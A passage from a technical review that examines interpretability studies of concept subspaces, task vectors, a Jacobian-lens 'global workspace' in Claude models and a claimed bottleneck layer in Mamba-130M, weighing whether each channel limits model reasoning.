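| 4,023-dimensional complement | 40.0% | 0% |
| Nothing, but with a clean prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

The model answers correctly 40% of the time without useful examples, so the recovery rates apply only to the 26 percentage points that the examples add. Tang and colleagues call the 40% baseline "corrupted" in one place and "zero-shot" (a prompt without examples) in another. The difference matters because corrupted examples may mislead the model.

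Swapping the subspace between prompts about two relations of the same entity, such as a country's capital and its language, redirected 58.8% of answers to the other relation. The rate was 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3% for a subspace fitted to an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no patch. Swapping the whole state worked in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other, about the same as the model's normal accuracy on those relations.

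In a third test, the researchers added noise to the activations of prompts that the model had answered correctly. When the noise was about twice as long as the activation, noise within the subspace cut accuracy to just over 20%. Noise of the same length in the complement, or in all directions, left accuracy at about two thirds. Noise in all directions is equivalent on average to noise in a random subspace, so it serves as a matched-rank control.

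The pattern was similar in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. At layer 27 of 28, patching a subspace of 45 dimensions out of 3,584 raised accuracy from 32.5% to 53.0%. Accuracy on the clean prompt was 57.0%, so the recovery rate was 83.7%. Patching the complement instead lowered accuracy to 21.0%, perhaps because combining a clean complement with a corrupted subspace produces a state that the model never normally reaches.

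These results are good evidence for premise 1, but another experiment by the same team weakens the case for premise 2. The team measured how adding examples to a prompt changes the activation in Llama-3-8B. They then took either the part of this change that lies in the subspace or the part that lies in its complement, and added it to a run without examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Full model | Subspace part only | Complement part only |
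|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 39% |
| 12 | 75% | 66% | 58% |

If accuracy without examples was about 40% here too, the complement alone supplied about half of the gain from 12 examples. It supplied none in the main experiment, possibly because the corrupted examples left misleading information in the subspace that outweighed the clean complement. Tang and colleagues therefore claim that the subspace is the dominant carrier of the task, not the only one.

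### Does the subspace carry the task or the answer?

By layer 30 the model has almost finished its computation and may already have computed the answer "Paris". The search selects directions that covary with the unembedding vectors of the right answers, so it would find the directions in which the model writes its answers even if they held no separate information about the task. In both the patching and the swap experiment, the source prompt asks about the same entity as the base prompt. Its activation can therefore already contain the answer the researchers are looking for, in which case the experiments could not distinguish transferring the answer "Paris" from transferring the task "give the capital".

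Using a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did, would show whether the subspace carries the task or the answer. We could patch the subspace's content from a clean prompt about Japan into a corrupted prompt about France. The model should answer "Paris" if the subspace carries the task and "Tokyo" if it carries the answer. Tang and colleagues don't report this test, and their random and cross-task controls can't replace it. Neither kind of control subspace is fitted to the relevant answers, so both explanations predict that these controls will fail.

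Some of their other tests bear on the question. They wrote prompts for five relations in three formats (symbols, questions and ordinary sentences) and measured how the activations cluster with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In the subspace, the score was 0.411 when they grouped the activations by relation and −0.007 when they grouped them by format. In the complement, the scores were 0.022 and 0.173, respectively. Activations in the subspace thus cluster by relation across different queries but not by format, as they should if the subspace represents the task. But the answers for one relation also resemble each other, since they are all cities or all languages, so a subspace that held only answers might produce similar clusters.

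However, the number of dimensions suggests that the subspace encodes more than which task the prompt demonstrates. The average activations of 34 relations differ in at most 33 directions, but the search selected 73. The gap was much larger in a translation experiment. Its prompts paired English words with either French or Spanish translations, such as "water → eau", and never named the language. One direction could distinguish the two rules, yet the same 98% criterion selected 92 dimensions, as one would expect if the subspace encoded the French and Spanish words themselves.

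Swapping these 92 dimensions changed the output language from French to Spanish in 66.7% of cases and from Spanish to French in 65.3%, while swapping the complement never changed it. In a recovery test on the same task, however, patching the subspace restored only 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the whole state. The recovery test appears to use the same patch as the Spanish-to-French swap, and it is unclear why it succeeded so much less often.

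When Tang and colleagues fitted a new subspace at every layer, swapping the whole state began to redirect answers in the middle layers, earlier than swapping only the subspace did. They suggest that the model represents the task first and compresses it later. But the results would fit equally well if the middle layers held the task in directions that a search based on answers misses, and the subspace became effective only as the answer formed.

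As irrelevant examples replaced relevant ones, accuracy fell and the activation's direction within the subspace moved away from the unembedding vector of the right answer. The correlation between alignment with that vector and accuracy was 0.787. Because the test uses the right answer as the ideal position in the subspace, it can't show that the subspace holds a task distinct from the answer.

For some experiments, the team instead fitted the subspace to the difference between activations for the task and for the entity, which could remove some information about the entity. They don't specify which experiments used this method. There is strong evidence that the subspace carries information that determines the answer, but weak evidence that it carries the task separately. Hendel and colleagues provide better evidence for a representation of the task, but they found it in a whole vector rather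 than a small subspace.

### How large is the subspace?

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for a subspace without using the answers. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and names the concept ("moon"). Canonical correlation analysis finds directions in two sets of activations whose values rise and fall together across the same inputs. Xu and colleagues applied a generalised version, which handles more than two sets, to layers 38 to 79 of the 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. The resulting directions carry information that stays consistent from layer to layer.

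To decide how many directions to keep, they shuffled which activation belonged to which concept 500 times, separately in each layer. They kept the directions whose agreement across layers was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, which left about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, or 14%.

With 24 examples in the prompt, patching the subspace around layer 40 reversed 91% of the effect of corrupting the descriptions in the examples and 88% of the effect of corrupting the answers. When the query itself was corrupted, patching reversed up to 98% of the effect. These figures are based on the log-probability of the right word, so they aren't directly comparable with Tang and colleagues' recovery rates, which are based on accuracy.

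The subspace was also sufficient in most layers, because the model performed almost normally when the researchers kept only the subspace's content. It was less clearly necessary. Even at the most sensitive layers, removing it lowered the log-probability by only a little more than 1, which cuts a probability to roughly a third of its former value, and this drop shrank as the number of examples grew. Other directions can evidently serve some of the same function, which counts against premise 2.

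This study avoids fitting the subspace to the answers, and the patches work halfway through the model instead of near the end. But the subspace holds at least some information about the answer. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues took the difference between the activations for two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit another set, and added it to the activations under that set. This shifted the model's preference from one concept to the other. The task stayed the same, so the subspace held information about which concept the description meant.

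The researchers then varied the subspace's size from 64 to 2,048 dimensions. Recovery kept increasing with size, even beyond the 1,180 dimensions that the shuffling test had selected. But at 2,048 dimensions, the content of the subspace was less consistent across layers and sets of examples. So the 1,180-dimension cutoff marks where the shared structure becomes weak, and dimensions beyond it still contribute to the causal effect.

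The size of the subspace depends on the model, the task, the search method and the chosen threshold. Even at the same 98% threshold, Tang and colleagues found between 61 and 74 dimensions, depending on how many prompts they used to estimate the subspace and how many examples each prompt contained. The difference is far larger when both the method and the task change. In Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues found 73 dimensions, while Xu and colleagues found about 1,245. Xu and colleagues' task covers 1,854 possible concepts, so it may require more directions.

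The result doesn't mean much if the subspace is too large. In Qwen2.5-3B, the shuffling test selected 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, or 75%, and random subspaces of that size often worked as well or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that smaller models rely less on one dominant subspace.

### When a single vector is too narrow

None of these patching experiments shows that the subspace limits performance. Tang and colleagues call theirs the "central causal bottleneck", but their evidence concerns mediation, and some of it suggests that the model isn't confined to the subspace. Accuracy from the subspace part alone levelled off at about 66% from four examples onwards, while the full model reached 75% with 12, so the additional examples must have helped partly through other directions. The subspace's number of dimensions showed no upward trend as examples were added.

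A narrow subspace could even be an advantage. In their theoretical analysis, Tang and colleagues consider examples (x, y) with y = w·x, where w varies between tasks only within r dimensions. A learner that knows these dimensions has to estimate only r numbers. With M examples and noisy answers, the error due to noise is roughly proportional to √(r/M), so estimating 4,096 numbers instead of 73 would make it about 7.5 times larger. This analysis doesn't directly describe the experiments, because the error bound holds only with at least as many examples as dimensions, and each prompt had only 12 examples. But it shows why using more directions needn't help if the tasks don't vary along them.

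The clearest evidence of a limit comes from task vectors. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into positive weights. Up to a constant, one layer of such a model can learn the map

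W = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

from the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and predict Wx for a query x. The rank of W can be as high as the number of examples. With weights βᵢ, a task vector combines them into one example first:

W = (Σ βᵢyᵢ)(Σ βᵢxᵢ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank 1 no matter how many examples went into it. That rank is a property of the map from queries to answers, whereas the 73 dimensions in Llama-3-8B describe how activations vary between prompts.

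Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, with "a" represented by (1, 0) and "A" by (0, 1). The full sum over the examples a → A and A → a gives a matrix that correctly swaps the two coordinates. With equal weights, the combined example maps (1, 1) to (1, 1). The resulting matrix sends both "a" and "A" to (1, 1), so its output identifies the letter but not the case.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-1 matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. All outputs of such a matrix lie on one line, and x and y are both outputs, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice to x multiplies it by c² and must return x, so c² = 1.

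The test of the prediction used LLaMA-7B with ten examples per prompt. Each task had a version that went in one direction, such as lower case to upper case, and a version that mixed both directions.

| Task | Normal prompt, one direction | Task vector, one direction | Normal prompt, both directions | Task vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
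| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

In the letter task, the model usually gave the right letter but chose its case almost at random, as in the calculation above. Task vectors still worked for copying (98%) and antonyms (73%, compared with 83% with a normal prompt). Dong and colleagues link these exceptions to the cases y = x and y = −x.

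The experiment is more convincing than the explanation, because a transformer can also carry the query forward unchanged through its residual stream, and then a rank-1 correction is enough to swap two items. If x and y are perpendicular unit vectors, subtracting (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ from the identity matrix gives a map that exchanges them exactly. Another explanation is that a task vector selects a function the model already has. "Give the opposite" is a familiar function that works in both directions, but "translate into whichever language this isn't" may not be familiar.

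Dong and colleagues also widened the channel in LLaMA-13B by replacing the activation at every arrow in the prompt, instead of only the last one, with a separate task vector. On the two-directional tasks with four examples, accuracy was 67.2% with a normal prompt, 70.4% with one task vector and 72.5% with several. With one to four examples in the prompt, using several vectors instead of one raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.1 points, about as much as it varied between trials. The additional vectors came from additional prompts, so the model also had information from more examples. This is at best weak support for premise 4, and it concerns a channel that the experimenters created. With a normal prompt, LLaMA-7B switched the case of letters without error, because it could use the examples directly and didn't have to pass the task through a single vector.

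## The limited set of verbalizable representations in language models

Task vectors are a narrow channel that experimenters impose, but Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claim that language models also have one of their own. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they argue that Claude models reason with a small set of representations tied to words the model could say, and that many parts of the network read and write them. They compare this set to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a shared store of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to the rest of the brain, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences. A bottleneck claim depends on whether this set carries the models' reasoning and whether its limited capacity makes that reasoning worse.

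### The Jacobian lens

The method starts from the residual stream activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to h_ℓ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at position t and every later position t′. This shift is roughly linear in the change, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final activation per unit change in one coordinate of h_ℓ.

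A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to need. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix, normalise the result and apply the model's own unembedding matrix W_U:

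lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later, on average across contexts. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector of one token.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the Jacobians in two contexts are

[0, 1; 2, 3] and [0, 1; 2, −3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The average is [0, 1; 2, 0]. The entries 3 and −3 cancel because that effect depends on the context. The activation (3, 1) becomes (1, 6). If "spider" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "web" has (0, 1), then "web" scores 6 and "spider" scores 1. An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the unembedding matrix directly. It would score "spider" 3 and "web" 1, because it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates.

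Averaging keeps only the effects on which contexts agree, so most effects cancel and a few directions survive. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured the resulting loss in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Across a gap of 39 layers, the lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Yet the lens could still recover "Italy" from a riddle about the country shaped like a boot, though the prompt never named it.

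In a related criticism, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the Jacobians are large for only a few pairs of positions, many of them with t = t′, and proposes leaving out the rest as noise. Gurnee and colleagues found fairly similar results when they averaged over only the current position or only later ones, so the choice of positions probably doesn't account for their main findings.

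### Why the J-space is not a subspace

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens vectors typically span the whole stream. Any activation is therefore a linear combination of lens vectors. Their J-space contains only the activations that are combinations of at most k lens vectors with no negative coefficients. They usually set k to 25 or less. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

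For example, the lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) span a plane, but with k = 1 their J-space is only three rays from the origin. It contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum, (2, 1), which any subspace containing both points would include.

The split between "inside" and "outside" is also less clean than for a subspace. With k = 1, the point of the J-space nearest to (2, 1) is (2, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1) that lies on another of the rays. With k = 2, (2, 1) itself would count as inside. So what Gurnee and colleagues call the non-J-space component of an activation can still contain lens vectors that were not among the k selected.

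The J-space is narrow because few of its vectors are active at once, not because it has few dimensions, like the channel in the earlier linear example. The model can use different vectors for each activation, so a fixed 25-dimensional subspace describes the J-space poorly. Widening the J-space would mean letting more vectors be active together, not adding dimensions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^100 ways to choose 25 vectors, so identifying the choice takes about 330 bits, before counting the coefficients. The true capacity must be lower, since many lens vectors are near-duplicates and the model surely doesn't use every combination.

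In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, where the lens yields almost nothing meaningful, the lens vectors collapse into a small linear subspace. In the layers where the proposed workspace operates, they spread across most of the residual stream.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these vectors, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two of them. If the columns of V are the lens vectors for a source token and a target token, the procedure is

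c = V⁺h,  h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the activation's two coefficients along the vectors, and σ swaps them. The component of the activation orthogonal to both vectors stays the same. Unlike a patch, the swap needs no second input, because both coefficients come from the activation itself.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which names no animal, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every position, it answered "6". Across 50 prompts with one unstated step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

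As with the concept subspaces in Llama-3-8B, one doubt is that the vector for "ant" might already contain the answer "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so it can't simply have been a swap of the answer. A second experiment also supports this conclusion. The researchers applied one swap, such as "France" for "China", to prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. For a single vector to supply the answers directly, it would have to contain all of them.

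The effect in that experiment was also uneven. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly active in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

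The researchers then asked whether any representation of a concept would work as well as one in the J-space. They built a vector for each concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a J-space component and the rest. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category and name it. The other test used 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step.

| What they swapped | Target item among the top five answers | Answer changed to match the new intermediate |
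|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the naming test and 10 to 15% in the reasoning test. The researchers rescaled the components to equal size in the naming test, so size doesn't explain the difference in that test.

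The naming results follow partly from how the lens works, since it selects directions by their effect on what the model says. The reasoning results are more informative, because the lens vector for "spider" is defined by its effect on saying "spider", which doesn't require it to change a count of legs. The last row bears on premise 2, that no other route can do the same work. The remaining directions lose most of their effect when they can't alter the J-space, so they seem to act mainly through it.

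### What the model loses without the J-space

Many tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept is active in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the lens vector for each passage's language with that of another language, for example Spanish with French. The model then said "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

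In the broader test, the researchers set the activation's projection onto each of the ten most active lens vectors to zero, at every position over a band of layers. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the prompts with an unspoken step from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It changed the model's predictions far less at most positions in ordinary text. Results on fourteen tasks fell into two groups. Ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, picking the odd one out and finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher dropped well below that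 of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the division as one between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. The tasks also roughly divide by how the model produces its answer. In the unaffected tasks it chooses from a few options or copies from the prompt, while in the impaired ones it has to come up with the words itself. Ablating vectors tied to words might hurt the second group more, even if reasoning had little to do with it. Trivia questions fit this explanation better, because the researchers elsewhere class simple factual recall as automatic.

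That explanation can't be complete, though. In one experiment, the model had to answer only "A" or "B", depending on whether it should repeat its last choice or switch. Swapping the vectors for repeating and switching reversed the answer, so the J-space can matter for a decision between two fixed options. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic writes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without the J-space, but mixed results on fourteen tasks don't support so strong a claim.

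Some multi-step computation also takes place outside the J-space. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in the order the calculation requires, and swapping these intermediate values changes the answer accordingly. But swapping the inputs 4 and 17 has almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. When the researchers traced what influenced the output for this prompt, most of the influence passed through parts of the activations that the lens doesn't identify. For premise 2, this means the J-space is at best a required route for certain intermediate results.

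### Tests on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude's activations, but Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts, and other groups have used the method on open models. In the widest replication, Wang and Reid ran the readout tests and eleven families of interventions on Qwen3.6-27B and two looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers 16 times. Wang and Reid conclude that both looped models have a workspace, meaning that the models represent concepts the lens can read and interventions can steer.

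In these models, some of the properties that appeared together in Claude appeared without the others. When Wang and Reid changed a concept that Huginn had computed itself, the change showed up in the model's output 98% of the time. But when they injected a new concept, Huginn failed to name it in all 97 attempts. Ouro could name injected concepts, but each of its loops tends to rebuild the original content, so an intervention has to continue through all the remaining loops to work. An ablation limited to one loop could easily suggest that the model doesn't need the removed content.

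Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the lens misses the roles that concepts play, which are all that differ between "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor". In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models from Google, a linear probe on the full residual stream identified who did what with almost perfect accuracy. On the J-space component, probe accuracy was close to chance and lower than on a random subspace of matched rank. Pushing activations along a role direction changed what two of the three models reported about roles, but it didn't change which person a model assigned to which role any more than control pushes did.

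The comparison with a random subspace slightly overstates the result, because a random projection keeps a blurred version of everything in the activation, whereas the J-space component keeps only its strongest words. The finding still supports Gurnee and colleagues' concession that the lens treats the workspace as a loose collection of concepts and can't show how they relate. The information these models need to reason correctly about who treated whom seems to lie mostly outside the J-space.

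Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens vectors. This specifically harmed role assignment in Gemma-3-27B-IT but not in the other two models. The two negative results are weak evidence because they ablated only one layer, and later layers may have restored the content, as in self-repair. Wang and Reid had one negative result that disappeared when they ablated ten directions instead of one.

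Anthropic also published invited responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) approach the work from the neuroscientific theory they helped develop. They exchanged several rounds of comments with study co-author Jack Lindsey as the work changed, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary reviews Anthropic's experiments but adds no new test of whether the J-space limits reasoning.

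### Layers, share of activity and capacity

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of a model from 0 to 100 and place the workspace between about layers 38 and 92. Within this band, the same concepts tend to stay active over neighbouring positions. In earlier layers the lens gives mostly noise, and in later layers its top tokens are the model's next words.

Since these measures all use the lens, the early layers might look empty only because the lens fails there. In an experiment that avoids this problem, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it was close to the activation for one country or the other, and a small change in the proportions could switch it between them. Something changes at this depth, but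 the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers hold no usable concepts, and the researchers leave that open. They also acknowledge that they chose the upper boundary partly after seeing the results.

Even inside the band, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what an equal number of random directions would explain. This small share can have large effects because later layers are sensitive to it. In the middle of the network, the next feed-forward block amplifies lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions.

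The estimate of capacity depends heavily on whether one counts active vectors or concepts. To count active vectors, the researchers added lens vectors to the approximation of an activation until the next one improved it less than a random direction would. To count concepts, they had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which words were among the top 25 in the lens at each comma.

| What they counted | Result |
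|---|---|
| Active lens vectors at one position and layer | About 25 (median) |
| Unrelated list words, in any workspace layer | About 6 |
| Unrelated list words, in a single layer | 1 to 2 |
| List words from one category, in any workspace layer | Nearly all 80 |

The last figure includes words the model hadn't processed yet. After a few animal names, the lens shows animals in general, so this probably reflects one category expressed through many vectors. The 25 active vectors may therefore represent far fewer than 25 ideas.

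The figure of six is not a memory limit in the usual sense, because the model only had to read the lists, and attention can still retrieve a word from its earlier position after it leaves the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues make this point when they compare the J-space with human working memory. The difference between six words and one or two shows that the model can spread concepts over several layers.

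All these figures probably miss part of what the model can put into words. The lens has no vector for "photosynthesis" or "blackmail" because each takes several tokens, and the researchers could not interpret some of its readouts. They built a substitute, the template lens, from average activations just before the model would say a given word. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the ordinary lens vectors couldn't do. A version for whole phrases explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5, but this followed a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with the 10%. If the workspace contains such phrases, it is larger than the J-space.

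### Would more capacity improve reasoning?

The swaps are good evidence for premise 1, and the experiments that hold the J-space fixed give some support to premise 2 for particular intermediate concepts. The ablations show that several kinds of task depend on the J-space. None of this shows that the tasks need more than the J-space can hold (premise 3) or that a larger one would help (premise 4).

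In one experiment that comes close to testing premise 3, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence while concentrating on something else. When it had to work out 3² − 2, the answer appeared near the top of the lens in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when it also had to think about citrus fruits. At tokens where one of these two tasks was present, the other was also present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that measured them in separate prompts. Two simple concepts, such as fruits and farm animals, shared tokens about as often as their control predicted.

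So an ongoing calculation seems to compete with other content. But the experiment measured what appeared in the lens, and the model never had to give the answer. It might have computed 7 without the number ranking high in the lens, or it might have paid less attention to the sum because the prompt contained two instructions. A direct test would keep the number of reasoning steps constant, vary how many intermediate results the model must hold at once, and check whether wrong answers become common near the estimated capacity.

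The closest evidence for premise 4 comes from school maths problems, where ablating the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing lets the model store in text what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. That is plausible, but writing out steps also gives the model more rounds of computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of J-space capacity. Ablating the J-space also can't show what widening it would do.

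Training rather than the architecture made this channel narrow, as with the concept subspaces in Llama-3-8B, which is some reason to doubt that widening it would help. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models to keep different numbers of concepts active and comparing their reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such an experiment, and neither do the replications on open models.

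## The claim that one layer of Mamba limits its performance

None of the experiments on Llama or Claude involved retraining the model with a wider channel. Mohan and colleagues did retrain a modified model, and they make the most direct claim of a limiting bottleneck in the work covered so far. In their ICML 2026 paper, they argue that layer 20 of Mamba-130M limits the model's performance. This model has 130 million parameters, 24 layers numbered from 0 to 23, and activations of 768 numbers. They report that multiplying activations in layer 20 by a constant improves performance, and that a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, performs even better on average. The results in the paper's tables contradict much of this argument.

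### Mamba's time step

Mohan and colleagues trace the bottleneck to a parameter that helps set Mamba's time step, Δ. In the update given earlier, A determines how much of the old state survives and B how the new input enters. Gu and Dao define both in continuous time and convert them into steps of length Δ:

A_step = exp(ΔA),  B_step = (ΔA)⁻¹ (exp(ΔA) − I) ΔB

Suppose the state is a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1. At Δ = 0.1, the layer keeps 90% of the old state and adds 10% of the new input. At Δ = 2, it keeps 14% and adds 86%. One token with Δ = 2 therefore erases as much of the state as 20 tokens with Δ = 0.1.

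Mamba computes a new Δ for every token:

Δ_t = softplus(b + f(x_t))

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), keeps the result positive. Here f is a learned linear function of the input and b is a learned bias, which the code calls dt_proj.bias. The bias sets the default time step, and f adjusts it for each token. With b = −2.25, a token for which f is 0 gets Δ = 0.1, and a token for which f is 4.1 gets Δ = 2.

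In an appendix on Mamba's weaknesses, Mohan and colleagues write that Δ is fixed after training, so the model can't adapt its time scale to the input. In fact, b is fixed after training, but Δ changes with the input. Most earlier state-space models used a fixed Δ, and Gu and Dao designed Mamba to remove this restriction.

### How the pipeline selects activations

The pipeline's first step is to choose a layer using stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in 2025. This method expresses a network's weights as a sum of sparsely used components. From the decomposition, Mohan and colleagues compute several statistics for each layer, including entropy, which they describe as a measure of how diverse the information is.

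| Layers | Effective rank | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 5.85 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 6.25 | 1.02 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 7.59 | 1.19 | 2.6 |
| 21 | 6.49 | 0.92 | 3.6 |
| 22–23 | 6.43 | 0.70 | 11.7 |

Entropy peaks at layer 20. The researchers interpret this as a sign that diverse information has to squeeze through a narrow subset of parameters.

The second step chooses activations within the layer. Mamba has no attention heads, but one can unroll its update and write each output as a weighted sum of earlier inputs. For one number of the state, the weight of token s in the output at token t is proportional to

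C_t × exp(a(Δ_(s+1) + … + Δ_t)) × Δ_s B_s

where a is negative, so the weight shrinks as more tokens come in between. The researchers average such weights to give each token an importance w_t between 0 and 1. They then define an "activation subspace" as

Σ w_t h_t

where h_t is the layer's hidden state at token t. This sum is one vector, not a subspace. For example, if three tokens have the hidden states (2, 1), (4, 0) and (1, 3) and the weights 0, 0.5 and 1, the result is (3, 3). The appendix numbers the "subspaces" from 0 to 767, so each one is apparently a single coordinate of this vector.

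Mohan and colleagues call a coordinate Δ-sensitive if its value varies a lot across texts from The Pile, a large text collection. With a threshold of 0.01, 668 of the 768 coordinates qualify. This step doesn't change Δ or measure how a coordinate responds to it. A coordinate would vary across texts even if Δ were constant, because the inputs differ. The researchers also apply the method to Hyena. Gu and Dao describe Hyena as using a long convolution in place of the recurrent layer, so it isn't clear what Δ-sensitivity would mean there.

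In the third step, the researchers set each of the 668 coordinates to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right. They multiplied a coordinate by 5 if zeroing it lowered accuracy by more than 2% (435 coordinates), and by 2 if zeroing it changed accuracy by 2% or less in either direction (155 coordinates). Zeroing any of the remaining 78 improved accuracy, and the researchers left these unchanged.

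These counts may be wrong. The group with the largest drops is reported to have 27 members, but the appendix lists 127. If 127 is correct, the groups add up to 768 coordinates instead of 668, the Δ-sensitivity filter excluded nothing, and 535 coordinates qualified for multiplication by 5.

### The reported gains

Mohan and colleagues tuned the multipliers on The Pile and used the same settings for every benchmark. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across five state-space models and six benchmarks. They write that these five are in addition to Mamba-130M, but their list of models has six names, including the steered Mamba and Stable-Mamba.

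The table gives the scores for Mamba-130M and Stable-Mamba, with GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size, for comparison. The first three tasks come from RULER and the other four from Long Range Arena, two collections of long-context tests. In needle retrieval, the model must find a fact hidden in unrelated text. In Pathfinder, it must decide whether a line connects two points in an image, which it reads as a sequence of pixels.

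| Task | Mamba | Steered Mamba | Stable-Mamba | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle retrieval | 84% | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| Aggregation | 67% | 67% | 73% | 59% |
| Question answering | 66.7% | 76% | 82% | 58% |
| ListOps (nested operations on lists) | 62% | 73% | 80% | 64% |
| Document retrieval | 61% | 61% | 60% | 20% |
| Image classification | 25% | 35.5% | 37% | 66.2% |
| Pathfinder | 60% | 74% | 95% | 100% |

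The reported gains are large for a change that needs no retraining, but the paper gives no error margins. Many scores are whole percentages, which would fit test sets of about 100 items. With 100 items, the gain in needle retrieval from 84% to 92% would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it could be due to chance. The gain on Pathfinder is too large to be explained that way.

Some of the other scores suggest a problem with the tests. Pathfinder is a yes-or-no task, so guessing should score about 50%, yet Mamba-2 scored 1% and MiniPLM-Mamba scored 4%. Scores this far below chance usually mean that a model gave its answers in the wrong format or that the scoring was reversed. If answer format affects scores that much, an improvement on Pathfinder may have little to do with memory.

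### Narrowness at layer 20

A bottleneck should have a low effective rank, but layer 20 has the highest in the table. Its effective rank of 7.59 is small compared with 768 dimensions, but the other layers have even lower values, so any limit from low rank should appear in them first. Mohan and colleagues describe the peak as "maximal information reorganization rather than simple compression". They also suggest that the model expands its representation at this depth to make up for having no direct access to distant tokens. This may be right, but a layer that expands the representation is not a bottleneck in the sense of having few dimensions.

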